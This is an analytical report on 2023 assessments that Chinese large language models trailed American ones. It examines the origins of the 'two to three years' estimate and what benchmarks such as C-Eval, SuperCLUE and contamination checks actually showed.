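# 2023 assessments that Chinese language models were falling further behind

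## Background: ChatGPT, China's models and the 2023 verdict

In 2023 many Western analysts judged that China's large language models trailed America's, usually estimating the gap at one to three years. They tended to blame Chinese censorship, US limits on chip sales and the weakness of the underlying models that Chinese laboratories had to work with. The judgment mattered outside the industry because Congress was debating AI regulation, which opponents warned would let China overtake the United States. Anyone who believed China was years behind could answer that the United States had time to regulate.

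### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. ChatGPT, the chatbot from the San Francisco company OpenAI, runs on one. During training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, compares its prediction with the real word, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve later predictions. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Chinese laboratories tried to match from 2020 to 2022, has 175 billion parameters.

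Parameter counts are a poor way to compare models because they leave out how much training each model received. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measures this. It is counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation), and researchers often give it in petaFLOP/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days, or some 3 × 10^23 FLOP. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a survey of 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, includes PanGu-α, a model from the electronics company Huawei. PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but its developers stopped training it after 796 petaFLOP/s-days, about a fifth of GPT-3's total.

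A foundation model is a large general model on which developers build other products and models. Training one is expensive, but adapting it can be very cheap. The Economist (2023), in *The Sino-American tech race*, gave the example of Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made from Meta's foundation model LLaMA for less than $600, when training something like GPT-4 cost perhaps $100 million. Many writers call a foundation model that has not been adapted a "base model". The frontier means the most capable models at a given date.

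A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Two models can be compared this way only if both have scores on the same test, and in these years they often didn't. Many of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's survey were trained only on Chinese text, and their developers scored them on Chinese-language benchmarks.

### From WuDao 2.0 to the July measures

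- May 2020: OpenAI announces GPT-3.
- June 2021: The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, releases WuDao 2.0. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* gives it 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times GPT-3's number.
- 7 October 2022: The US government imposes export controls on the most advanced AI chips, and on chipmaking tools, bound for China. The chips include Nvidia's A100 and H100, which The China Project's *ChatGPT and China* describes as ideal for training LLMs.
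- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT, which passes 100 million users within two months, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From ChatGPT to ChatCCP*.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4. On 16 March the Chinese search company Baidu unveils its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a poor reception.
- April 2023: The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator and chief censor, publishes draft rules for generative AI (the April draft).
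- 2 June 2023: The journal Foreign Affairs publishes *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding.
- July 2023: The regulator issues the final rules (the July measures). It had weakened several of the draft's tougher provisions, as Gordon (2023), in *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up*, reported for Fortune.

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, call the two events of autumn 2022 "dual shocks" to China's developers. Within two months, the developers had lost legal access to the best hardware and seen the release of ChatGPT, an American product they had no match for.

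Western commentary had leaned the other way only a year or two before. Beijing had made AI a national priority in 2017, and by Gordon's account China soon matched or passed the United States in the number of AI research papers, while experts expected its huge population's personal data to give it an inherent advantage in training. When WuDao 2.0 appeared, Forbes called it "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China", and Reason, in *Amazing New Chinese A.I.-Powered Language Model Wu Dao 2.0 Unveiled*, told GPT-3 to "move on over". VentureBeat asked how the United States might catch up and quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who called the country's unpreparedness a "national emergency". In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, the Pentagon's former chief software officer, said America had no "competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years", according to Tech Wire Asia's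 *China is way ahead in the AI game, leaving the US behind*.

Much of the excitement over WuDao 2.0 rested on its parameter count, though that figure covered a family of separate models. A more measured assessment had appeared in January 2021, when the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, found that America still held a substantial lead and that China was quickly narrowing it.

### The verdict and who gave it

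ChatGPT ended that mood within weeks. In *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT*, published by the news site Semafor in February 2023, Matsakis (2023) wrote that China remained "largely a follower" in advanced AI. She said that for a decade its companies and institutes had often produced their versions of new models one to two years after the Americans. By May The Economist was reporting that "those in the know" put China two or three years behind in foundation models. In the South China Morning Post's *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*, Stephen Roach, an economist who has taught a course on China at Yale, recalled that a few years earlier China had looked well placed to threaten America's lead, but he thought language models had changed the competition.

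Toner, Xiao and Ding gave the verdict its best-known wording in June, when they said China was "years, not months" behind. Toner worked at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, while Xiao and Ding were political scientists at Columbia and George Washington University. In July Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the gap at 18 months in an interview for DW's *AI: How far is China behind the West?* (2023). Officials made the fewest such assessments. A plain statement from an American official is hard to find, and the clearest came from China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, who conceded in March that "China must wait" for results comparable to ChatGPT's, according to The Nation's *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower*.

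There are fewer independent sources than texts, because Ding co-wrote both the survey and the Foreign Affairs article. He also discussed the survey's findings in a June interview (Ding, in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*) and quoted the article to the Senate intelligence committee in September (Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*).

Not everyone agreed. A Microsoft executive told journalists in February that America was only months ahead, and named BAAI as one of three world leaders, alongside Google's DeepMind and the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership. Matsakis printed the remark as a dissent. Ding and Xiao themselves had written in April that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the Western state of the art. They may have changed their minds later, but I think the timing of their survey explains the difference. The survey covered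 models only up to the end of 2022, so it could not compare any Chinese model with GPT-4.

Censorship, chips and weak base models were the three usual explanations, though the lists varied. Taipei Times (2023) reported the common view that Chinese developers had less data to train on and had to stop their chatbots from giving politically incorrect answers. Export controls were the obvious reason to suspect chips. Ding made most of the case for weak base models. He found nothing in the 26 surveyed models like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of improving a model with human ratings of its answers. He thought this method, more than size, separated ChatGPT from GPT-3, and that OpenAI had found it because its researchers, unlike those at Alibaba or Tencent, did not have to meet revenue targets. The Economist instead named data, hardware and expertise, and treated censorship mainly as something that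 slowed businesses' adoption of the technology.

Chip controls explain the verdict less well than the other factors do. They began in October 2022, so they cannot explain why Chinese equivalents of GPT-3, which came out in 2021 and 2022, were so late. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Matsakis that the controls were unlikely to put China at a significant disadvantage over the next few years. In early 2023, they were a reason to expect difficulties later.

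### Size and direction

The claim that Chinese models were behind concerns the size of the gap at one date, while the claim that they were falling further behind means the gap was growing. A country can be three years behind and still be catching up.

Toner, Xiao and Ding mainly claim that the gap is large. They also claim that Chinese laboratories advanced by reproducing and adjusting research from abroad, so a slowdown elsewhere would probably slow them too. This dependence does not imply that the gap was growing, because a follower who copies quickly may stay the same distance behind for years. Ding told the Senate that the American lead "should endure", which is also compatible with a steady gap.

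A modest search found only one outright statement from 2023 that the gap was widening. In December, Su Lian Jye, chief analyst at the research company Omdia, spoke of "technology gaps" that "widen with the West due to the advent of GPT and Google's Gemini". This is one analyst's opinion, though both Greater Kashmir, an Indian newspaper, and Tech Wire Asia's *China vs the US in AI race* carried it. Greater Kashmir took the remark from the South China Morning Post. The trade press may contain other such statements.

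Forecasts that China would fall further behind were a little more common. The China Project expected the chip disadvantage to grow as Western companies moved to newer hardware. Scharre told DW much the same, but said freely downloadable models could make the chip controls ineffective, since a company that has a trained model no longer needs the chips to train it. The Economist described only the gap in private investment as widening, and found it hard to imagine either country building an unbridgeable lead in models.

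| 2023 | Who | Size of the gap | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Matsakis | one to two years | not stated |
| February | Microsoft executive, in Matsakis | months | not stated |
| April | Ding and Xiao | "not far behind" | not stated |
| April | The China Project | not stated | forecast: chip disadvantage will grow |
| May | The Economist | two or three years | widening in investment only |
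| June | Toner, Xiao and Ding | "years, not months" | not stated |
| July | Scharre, in DW | 18 months | forecast: "likely to widen" |
| September | Ding | "years, not months" | US lead "should endure" |
| December | Su, in Greater Kashmir | not stated | widening |

The estimates in the middle column are weak evidence that the gap was widening. Ding put the lag behind GPT-3 at one and a half to two years, and by mid-2023 people were talking about two or three. But Ding was counting from release dates and benchmark results, while the later figure was an informed guess about the whole field. Scharre's estimate of 18 months came from the same summer, so the experts disagreed with each other by more than any trend one could draw through their numbers. The question of direction became more prominent in 2024. China Daily (2024) reported that, after OpenAI showed its video model, Sora, in February,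 people across China were asking whether the gap was widening.

### Three ways to state a gap

Most of the 2023 estimates are time lags, the number of months between the first US model to reach some level and the first Chinese model to reach it. Analysts can also measure the gap as the difference in scores on a benchmark at one date, or as the ratio of training compute between each side's leading models. Compute measures effort, and a laboratory that trains more efficiently can reach the same ability with less compute.

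Benchmark scores, training compute and release dates can give very different pictures of the race to match GPT-3. In July 2021 the English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of English comprehension, which put China ahead on that measure. In October the Chinese company Inspur released Yuan 1.0, which had taken 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days to train, 1.12 times GPT-3's 3,650. But Yuan 1.0 appeared more than sixteen months after GPT-3. All three figures come from Ding and Xiao, and someone writing in late 2021 could have used them to report that China was leading, level or well over a year behind. The compute ratio makes China look strongest because it compares a new model with an old one.

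The gap can also widen in points while it narrows in months. If the best US models gain 10 points a year on some index and the best Chinese model scores 10 points lower, the lag is twelve months. If the US models later gain 20 points a year and the best Chinese model scores 15 points lower, the difference in score has grown by half, but the lag has fallen to nine months. This matters here because progress at the frontier has not kept a constant pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), reports the US–China gap as a lag in months, which allows a direct comparison with the "18 months" and "two or three years" of 2023.

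## Surveys and tests of Chinese models

Epoch AI had no such index in 2023, so comparisons of Chinese and American models had to rely on what developers had published or on the few tests that gave models from both countries the same questions. Ding and Xiao surveyed the published record for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Their April 2023 survey was more favourable to Chinese models than the article they co-wrote in June.

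### The April 2023 survey

Ding and Xiao picked the 26 most significant Chinese models of 2020 to 2022, judged by parameter count and training compute, and did not claim that the list was complete. They recorded who built and funded each model, what data and hardware went into it, how it scored and who could use it. They read the developers' papers and interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories, some of whom had worked on the models. They followed the Chinese debate in the press, on the messaging app WeChat and on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. To study the terms of access, they applied in January 2023 to use the four models or platforms that were open to the public. Their performance figures come from the developers.

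The sample is less relevant to ChatGPT than its size suggests. At least eleven of the 26 models work with images or video. One, ConSERT, is a small text model that its developers trained on a single graphics chip in a few minutes. Seven of the models date from 2022, the year before Chinese models were widely judged to be falling further behind. Four of those seven generate pictures or video, one is for Arabic, and one, BaGuaLu, was mainly a demonstration of what a Chinese supercomputer could train. The seventh, GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and its partners released in August 2022, is the only general text model in Chinese and English among them. Ding and Xiao's table gives no benchmark result for it.

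Ding and Xiao judged performance in two ways. One was parameter count, which they took as a rough proxy for ability because language models tend to improve predictably as they grow, a pattern researchers call "scaling laws". They wrote that Chinese developers had released models larger than GPT-3 within a year of its announcement, and named PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0, but only PanGu-α was released that soon.

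Ding and Xiao also cited BaGuaLu, a "mixture-of-experts" model with 14.5 trillion parameters. Such a model consists of many smaller networks, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them, so developers can add huge numbers of parameters without much extra training. M6-10T, an Alibaba model of the same type, had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about 1/57 of the training compute. Ding and Xiao were aware of the problem with comparing models by size, and noted that the race for size had slowed after DeepMind found, with its Chinchilla model, that more training data might matter as much as more parameters.

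The other way was to look at Chinese models' scores on Western benchmarks. Some Chinese models had learned from English text as well as Chinese, and the best result among them was ERNIE 3.0's record score on SuperGLUE, a comprehension benchmark. To compare its image generator ERNIE-ViLG with OpenAI's DALL-E, Baidu ran English captions through its own translation service. The team behind another generator, CogView, did something similar, and both teams reported that they had beaten DALL-E. NÜWA, a generator of images and video, achieved the best known results on eight tasks, but it is hard to classify as Chinese because Microsoft's Asian research laboratory developed it with Peking University.

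Ding and Xiao concluded from this evidence that the top Chinese models were "not far behind" the best in the West, but warned that English and Chinese models were hard to compare.

### WuDao 2.0, a misread number

The survey also carefully describes WuDao 2.0, whose 1.75 trillion parameters impressed the Western press in 2021. At the model's launch, BAAI claimed the best results yet on nine international benchmarks.

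Ding and Xiao listed the separate models that made up the WuDao 2.0 family. Wen Yuan 2.0 handled language, WenLan 2.0 linked images with text, CogView generated images, and M6, a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua, worked with both images and text. None of them could do everything the press had attributed to WuDao 2.0, from writing text to predicting how proteins fold.

Wen Yuan 2.0 is the natural model in this family to compare with GPT-3. It came in an ordinary version with 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and a mixture-of-experts version with 198 billion. In Ding and Xiao's table, the largest versions of all the family's members add up to only about 1.2 trillion parameters, including a trillion-parameter M6 from the day before the launch. BAAI never published a paper that clearly described a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so outsiders could not check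 what the number referred to.

A language model's benchmark score depends partly on how testers word the questions. Ding and Xiao thought that WuDao's developers may have worded theirs differently from OpenAI, so WuDao's scores were not necessarily comparable with GPT-3's.

Toner, Xiao and Ding used WuDao 2.0 again in June as their main example of Chinese hype. It is a good example of hype but weak evidence of a lag. Discounting the claim that it had 1.75 trillion parameters removes a reason to think China was ahead in 2021, but doesn't show how far behind it was.

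### Why April and June disagree

Ding and Xiao co-wrote both the survey that described Chinese models as "not far behind" and the assessment two months later that put the gap at "years, not months". The main reason for the difference is probably that the survey's sample ended early. Its last model came out two days before ChatGPT, and the Western models it used for comparison, such as GPT-3 and DALL-E, dated from 2020 and 2021.

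The two verdicts also use different units. In April Ding and Xiao were comparing scores and sizes, and in June they were counting years.

Toner, Xiao and Ding dropped parameter count as a proxy for capability. The benchmark results came from the developers, who choose which tests to run, which rival to compare against and which results to publish. The survey's table has a column for each model's significance and benchmarks, and that column lists almost nothing but records and victories. SuperGLUE was also a poor guide to what made ChatGPT popular, because a model can do very well on short comprehension exercises and still be bad at following a user's instructions through a long conversation.

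Xiao and Ding also had new material by June, mainly conversations with Chinese researchers and the first reviews of Baidu's chatbot. They had no new test, and their June article gives no benchmark scores for Chinese models. Its verdict was a better guide to mid-2023 than the survey's because it took account of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the survey's evidence was more systematic.

### Ernie Bot's debut

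At Ernie Bot's launch in March 2023, Baidu showed only prerecorded examples. Toner, Xiao and Ding called this a telltale sign that the chatbot would do badly in live conversation. They added that early users had given it mediocre reviews at best and that it struggled with basic maths and translation. Journalists who tried it found that it gave stock answers about Xi Jinping and refused to discuss other political subjects.

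Early reviews and the avoidance of live demonstrations are weak evidence of a model's ability. A company may avoid a live demonstration because its product is weak, or because one embarrassing answer about politics on stage would hurt it more than a dull launch. The early reviewers did not use a fixed list of questions, and nobody counted how often ChatGPT failed the same ones. People also remember a chatbot's silliest mistakes, and ChatGPT made plenty of those.

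Most people could not use Ernie Bot, the best-known Chinese chatbot, during the five months in which the Western verdict formed, so few outsiders could check that verdict. Baidu opened the chatbot to the general public in August 2023, when the government approved a first batch of eight models, according to *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, a comment from MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China.

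### Exams in Chinese

In May, Huang, Bai and colleagues (2023) published *C-EVAL*, a set of 13,948 exam questions in Chinese across 52 subjects, from middle-school physics to the qualifying exams for doctors and accountants. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. The researchers, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua, tested twelve models, giving each one five solved examples before every question.

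GPT-4 came first with 68.7%, followed by ChatGPT with 54.4% and Claude, a chatbot from the American company Anthropic, with 54.2%. The best Chinese model, from the start-up MiniMax, scored 49.0%. GLM-130B scored 40.3%, barely more than the 38.8% of Meta's LLaMA, which was half its size and was trained on only a little Chinese text.

These results carry more weight because the test suited Chinese models. OpenAI had not tailored its models to Chinese, and the questions include subjects that few American developers would think of. MiniMax beat ChatGPT by 73.5% to 60.7% on Mao Zedong Thought, and also led on modern Chinese history, art and Chinese literature. The overall gap of 5.4 points therefore averages a Chinese lead in local knowledge with a much larger American lead elsewhere, including 12.3 points in science, technology and mathematics.

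Huang and colleagues also grouped eight difficult subjects in mathematics, physics and chemistry into a subset called C-EVAL HARD. GPT-4 scored 54.9% on it and ChatGPT 41.4%, while MiniMax fell to 27.3%, close to guessing. LLaMA did slightly better than MiniMax and GLM-130B. Chinese and American general chatbots looked similar on easy questions but quite different on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

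The size of the gap depends on whether the models are shown solved examples. The C-Eval project page also gives results for tests without examples, in which ChatGPT leads GLM-130B by 7.0 points, compared with 14.1 points when examples are included.

When the models were prompted to write out their reasoning before answering, GPT-4's score hardly changed, but GLM-130B's fell from 40.3% to 28.6%. MiniMax had no overall score in this format because its service withdrew any reply that contained something it treated as sensitive, such as a politician's name or a discussion of war. Huang and colleagues could report only MiniMax's results in science and mathematics.

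The twelve models tested did not include Ernie Bot or any model from Alibaba. A gap in points also can't be converted into years without more information. C-Eval shows that in May 2023 no Chinese model in the test had reached the level of ChatGPT, which was then about five and a half months old.

*BatGPT* (2023), a July paper by the developers of a Chinese model with 15 billion parameters, reported that the model scored 57.4% on C-Eval, three points above ChatGPT's score in May. Taken at face value, this puts a Chinese model level with ChatGPT seven or eight months after ChatGPT's release, which would be hard to reconcile with a lag of two or three years.

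There are good reasons not to take BatGPT's result at face value. Huang and colleagues had found in May that no model with fewer than 50 billion parameters scored as much as ten points above guessing, yet BatGPT, with 15 billion, was now 32 points above it. BatGPT led ChatGPT by about ten points in both the social sciences and the humanities, but on the hard subjects it scored 36.9% against ChatGPT's 41.4%. Chinese developers may have improved their models very fast in the spring of 2023, but from May onwards they also had a public test to aim at, and a model trained on Chinese exam papers will do well on a Chinese exam.

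Even a genuine 57.4% would be weak evidence of whether the gap was widening or narrowing. Chinese models were bound to pass ChatGPT's fixed score eventually, and GPT-4 already scored eleven points higher.

### Open questions and user votes

*SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tried to test models on the tasks people use chatbots for, since most people do not use them to answer multiple-choice questions. Xu's team wrote 600 open questions in Chinese, half of them follow-ups to the other half, in ten categories that included small talk, role-playing, coding and calculation. GPT-4 compared the tested model's answer to each question with ChatGPT's and chose the better one or declared a tie. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it won or tied.

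| Model | C-Eval, all subjects | C-Eval, hard subjects | SuperCLUE, multiple choice | SuperCLUE, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.7 | 54.9 | 70.7 | 94.6 |
| ChatGPT | 54.4 | 41.4 | not tested | the standard of comparison |
| Claude-instant (lighter version of Claude) | 45.9 | 35.5 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| MiniMax | 49.0 | 27.3 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Ernie Bot | not tested | not tested | 56.7 | 50.5 |
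| GLM-130B (chat version in SuperCLUE) | 40.3 | 30.3 | 57.2 | 42.5 |

This test gave Ernie Bot its first proper score. In July, four months after the bad reviews, it won or tied about half of its contests with ChatGPT. It was still the weaker of the two, because that half includes ties and it lost the rest outright. But it did well where early users had mocked it, winning or tying 60% of the calculation questions and 71% of the logic and reasoning questions. Each category has only 60 questions, and Baidu had updated the model since March, so the results don't show that the reviewers were wrong. They do suggest that first impressions from March were a poor basis for a judgment in June.

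SuperCLUE also shows that multiple-choice tests can hide large differences between models. Xu and colleagues turned the open questions into four-choice ones and ran the models again. Seven of the eight Chinese models scored between 55 and 61 on the multiple-choice version, while the eight ranged from 27 to 65 on the open version.

The two countries' models differed most on the follow-up questions. GPT-4 and Claude-instant did as well on these as on the opening questions, while every Chinese model did worse, with MiniMax falling from 65 to 47. ChatGPT was useful in large part because it could hold a conversation over several turns, and neither parameter counts nor exam scores would have shown the Chinese models' weakness at this.

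GPT-4's 94.6 deserves some suspicion because GPT-4 was the judge. Xu and colleagues had people rate a sample of the answers and found about 80% agreement with GPT-4's ratings. That supports the ranking of the Chinese models against one another, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 was fair when comparing its own answers with ChatGPT's.

Xu's team also ran a site where Chinese users put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better reply. The idea came from Chatbot Arena, which does the same for English speakers. From 15 May they gathered about 9,900 votes, which put MiniMax (86.7) marginally ahead of Claude-instant (86.0). This is weak evidence that China had drawn level, since GPT-4 was not on the site and the team had too little access to Ernie Bot and two other well-known Chinese chatbots to include them. The scores are also so high overall that users must have called many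 ties. RWKV-world-7B, a small open model, won or tied only 12% of the open questions but scored 80% with voters. People who ask casual questions often cannot tell a good model from a mediocre one, so rankings from votes tend to make the field look closer than it is.

MERICS later wrote that many Chinese models had become competitive on global leaderboards, especially in Chinese. It was describing a later stage than these tests, since the government had by then approved 117 models, up from a first batch of eight in August 2023.

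### Chinese models on American foundations

Comparing countries' models requires knowing which country each model comes from, which was often unclear in 2023. Meta released LLaMA that February, and Chinese developers quickly began to build on it.

A laboratory can build on LLaMA in two ways, which mean different things for the gap. It can copy LLaMA's published design and train its own model from scratch, but it still has to pay for the chips and collect the data. Or it can download the trained model and continue from there, as the developers of Chinese-LLaMA did. They added Chinese words to LLaMA's vocabulary and trained it further on Chinese text, then made a second model, Chinese-Alpaca, by teaching it to follow instructions. Ziya-13B, from the Chinese research institute IDEA, also started from LLaMA. MERICS wrote that many Chinese models based their design on open models, above all Meta's,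 and that Chinese companies would find it much harder to develop models with Chinese technology alone.

Ziya-13B is a cheap adaptation of a model that Meta paid to train, so counting it as Chinese credits China with Meta's training run. This matters most with multiple-choice tests, which can make such a model look as good as Baidu's flagship, Ernie Bot. Both scored 56.7 on SuperCLUE's four-choice questions, but on the open questions Ziya-13B scored 22, less than half of Ernie Bot's result.

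The adapted models also did poorly on Chinese exams. Chinese-LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, scored 33.3% on C-Eval, and Chinese-Alpaca scored 26.7%, barely above guessing. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) gives 41.6% for the later version of Chinese-LLaMA built on Meta's Llama 2, and 44.0% for the matching Chinese-Alpaca. Some of the gain may come from better Chinese training, but Llama 2 was also a better starting point. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, scored higher than both, at 50.3%, without any special adaptation to Chinese. Further training on Chinese text lowered its score slightly, to 49.1%. The Chinese version pulled ahead only after instruction training, scoring 51.5% against 50.7% for Mistral's own instruction-trained version.

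Models of this kind almost inevitably follow the frontier, because each new release from Meta or Mistral improves them but they cannot get far ahead of it. This fits the June article's image of a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. It also gives reason to doubt that the gap would widen on its own as long as Western companies kept giving away strong models.

It is harder to say how much the leading Chinese chatbots depended on foreign work. Tsinghua trained GLM-130B itself, on English and Chinese text. MiniMax and Baidu did not disclose how they had built or trained their models, so their scores do not show where the products' abilities came from.

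### Fresh questions and familiar ones

All these scores may be inflated by what testers call contamination. Language models learn from web text, which can include benchmark questions or close copies of them. A model trained on those questions may have partly memorized the answers, and its score will then overstate how well it handles new problems.

Huang and colleagues tried to keep C-Eval's questions out of models' training data. They avoided the national college entrance exam, whose questions are all over the Chinese internet, and used mock exams and local school papers. Most of these came as PDF or Word files, which are less likely than web pages to end up in training data. Two other Chinese benchmarks, AGIEval and MMCU, had taken their questions straight from the national exams. Huang and colleagues also kept the answers to C-Eval's 12,342 test questions private, so developers had to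 submit a model's replies to get a score. But a private answer key does not stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar exam questions, and the rise in C-Eval scores in the summer of 2023 is what one would expect if some developers did so.

The direct way to check for contamination is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones and see whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang's team, at the American data company Scale AI, hired people to write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and matched them to the originals by the number of steps and the size of the answers. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new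 ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. A model that scores lower on the new problems has probably seen the old ones.

| Model | Developer's country | Old questions (%) | New questions (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | United States | 76.0 | 75.0 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | United States | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
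| Phi-2 | United States | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | France | 59.1 | 55.7 | −3.5 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | China | 68.5 | 65.0 | −3.5 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | China | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | China | 18.7 | 21.7 | +3.1 |

Yi-6B-Chat, a small model from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, had the largest drop in score of all the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, but the other results do not support a general conclusion that Chinese scores were inflated. Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's small Llama 3 fell by more than six points, and the larger Yi model fell by exactly as much as Mixtral. Zhang and colleagues found the most consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families, and described a milder version of the same pattern in Yi. DeepSeek's model did better on the new questions, but this probably means little. A model that specialises in mathematics should get far more than a fifth of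 school arithmetic questions right, and the automatic marking, which looks for the last number in a reply, may have missed many of its correct answers.

The drop seems to be related more to a model's weakness than to its country of origin. None of the strongest models lost much, including Mistral's largest, though Mistral's smaller models did. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had kept the test out of the training data for only its largest model. They thought it more likely that a sufficiently capable model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the questions.

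This still affects the comparison between countries, because the strongest models in 2023 were American. GPT-4 was 22.6 points ahead of Yi-34B-Chat on the old questions and 27.3 points ahead on the new ones. Yi's deficit against GPT-3.5 Turbo grew from 7.5 points to 10.0. Contamination therefore probably made Chinese models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they were, but corrections of this size would not turn a gap of months into one of years. The test covered only three Chinese models and one kind of English arithmetic problem, which is too little to support a more precise conclusion or to show whether BatGPT's score on C-Eval owed more to ability or to practice.

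## Interviews, testimony and the "two to three years" estimate

None of these tests measured a gap in years. The most repeated figure of 2023, that Chinese language models were two to three years behind American ones, came from conversations with people in the field. Its reliability depends on who those people were and what they meant by "behind".

### Where the number came from

The Economist had published the two-to-three-year estimate by 13 May, attributing it to unnamed people "in the know". *Why China Lags Behind in Artificial Intelligence*, a post of excerpts from the magazine on the blog Law in Action, soon dropped the attribution and stated the lag as fact. The Economist supported its explanations for the lag with data, such as the shares of all websites that are in English (56%) and Chinese (1.5%), but gave no data for the lag itself.

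Only Toner, Xiao and Ding gave a source for the estimate. They wrote in Foreign Affairs on 2 June that Chinese AI researchers they had spoken with believed Chinese models were "at least two or three years behind" the best American ones, and perhaps further. They didn't say how many researchers they had asked, where the researchers worked or when the conversations took place. Leaving out the names made sense, since a researcher in Beijing could get into trouble for disparaging Chinese AI to American scholars, but it also means nobody else can ask the researchers what they meant.

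In the autumn, Ludovica Meacci and Pia Hüsch repeated the figure in *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. They wrote that Chinese models "are thought to be two to three years behind" the American state of the art, without saying who thought so. The wording is close to that of the Foreign Affairs article, which may be their source, but it omits "at least" and the mention of Chinese researchers. Meacci and Hüsch also judged that Baidu had improved Ernie Bot between March and August, yet their estimate of the gap matched the one The Economist had printed in May.

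The estimate therefore appears three times but comes from at most two sets of informants, who may overlap. The Economist's writers used Ding and Xiao's survey to show how many Chinese models depended on Nvidia chips, so they knew the pair's work and could have spoken to some of the same people.

Overlap would not make the estimate wrong. Researchers inside Chinese laboratories were better placed than any foreigner to judge, because they knew about their employers' unreleased models and how many chips they had to work with. But they also had reasons to be gloomy that spring, with GPT-4 a few months old, and researchers who want bigger budgets benefit from stressing how far behind they are. The estimate is best read as reflecting the mood of some well-informed people in the first half of 2023.

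### What "behind" meant

The only estimate with a definition was lower than two to three years. In his June interview, Ding agreed that Chinese models were closer to one year behind than to five or ten, then said that Chinese laboratories had taken a year and a half to two years to match GPT-3. That same month, he published the article quoting researchers who said "at least two or three years".

The two figures can both be right. Ding measured the delay for models that Chinese developers had already matched. His informants were talking about ChatGPT and GPT-4, which no Chinese model had yet matched, so they could only estimate the delay.

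"Two or three years behind" can mean two things. One is that the best Chinese models of June 2023 were about as good as the best American models of mid-2020 to mid-2021, when GPT-3 led the field. That is hard to reconcile with C-Eval, on which MiniMax came close to ChatGPT overall. The other is that Chinese laboratories would need two or three years to match what American laboratories already had. In that case, a Chinese equal of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, would have been expected between March 2025 and March 2026.

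The two readings agree only if both countries advance at a steady pace. If China speeds up, it can be three years behind on the first reading and one year behind on the second. Nobody who used the number in 2023 said which reading they meant. The second is a forecast, so later releases could prove it wrong.

### Russell and Ding at the Senate

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the only sworn assessment of the gap by someone who had just visited China. He testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023, alongside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher from Montreal. Late in the hearing, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, asked which country was closest to the United States in AI and whether it was China.

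In his answer, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Russell named Britain first because of its universities and DeepMind. He thought Americans had "slightly overstated the level of threat" from China. He said Chinese developers had "mostly been building copycat systems" that turned out to be much weaker than those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He had visited China a month earlier and talked to the main institutions working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person. He had also sat on a panel in Tianjin for an award to China's top 50 AI start-ups, and estimated that about 40 of them had state security as their main customer.

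He thought this explained why China was so good at recognising faces, voices and even people's gait, but was not close in reasoning and planning. He added that China was ruining a fairly good academic sector by making researchers meet numerical publication targets. But he didn't think China was out of the race. Its government had declared that it wanted to lead the world, and he believed it was probably spending more public money than Washington, though Chinese private investment was smaller.

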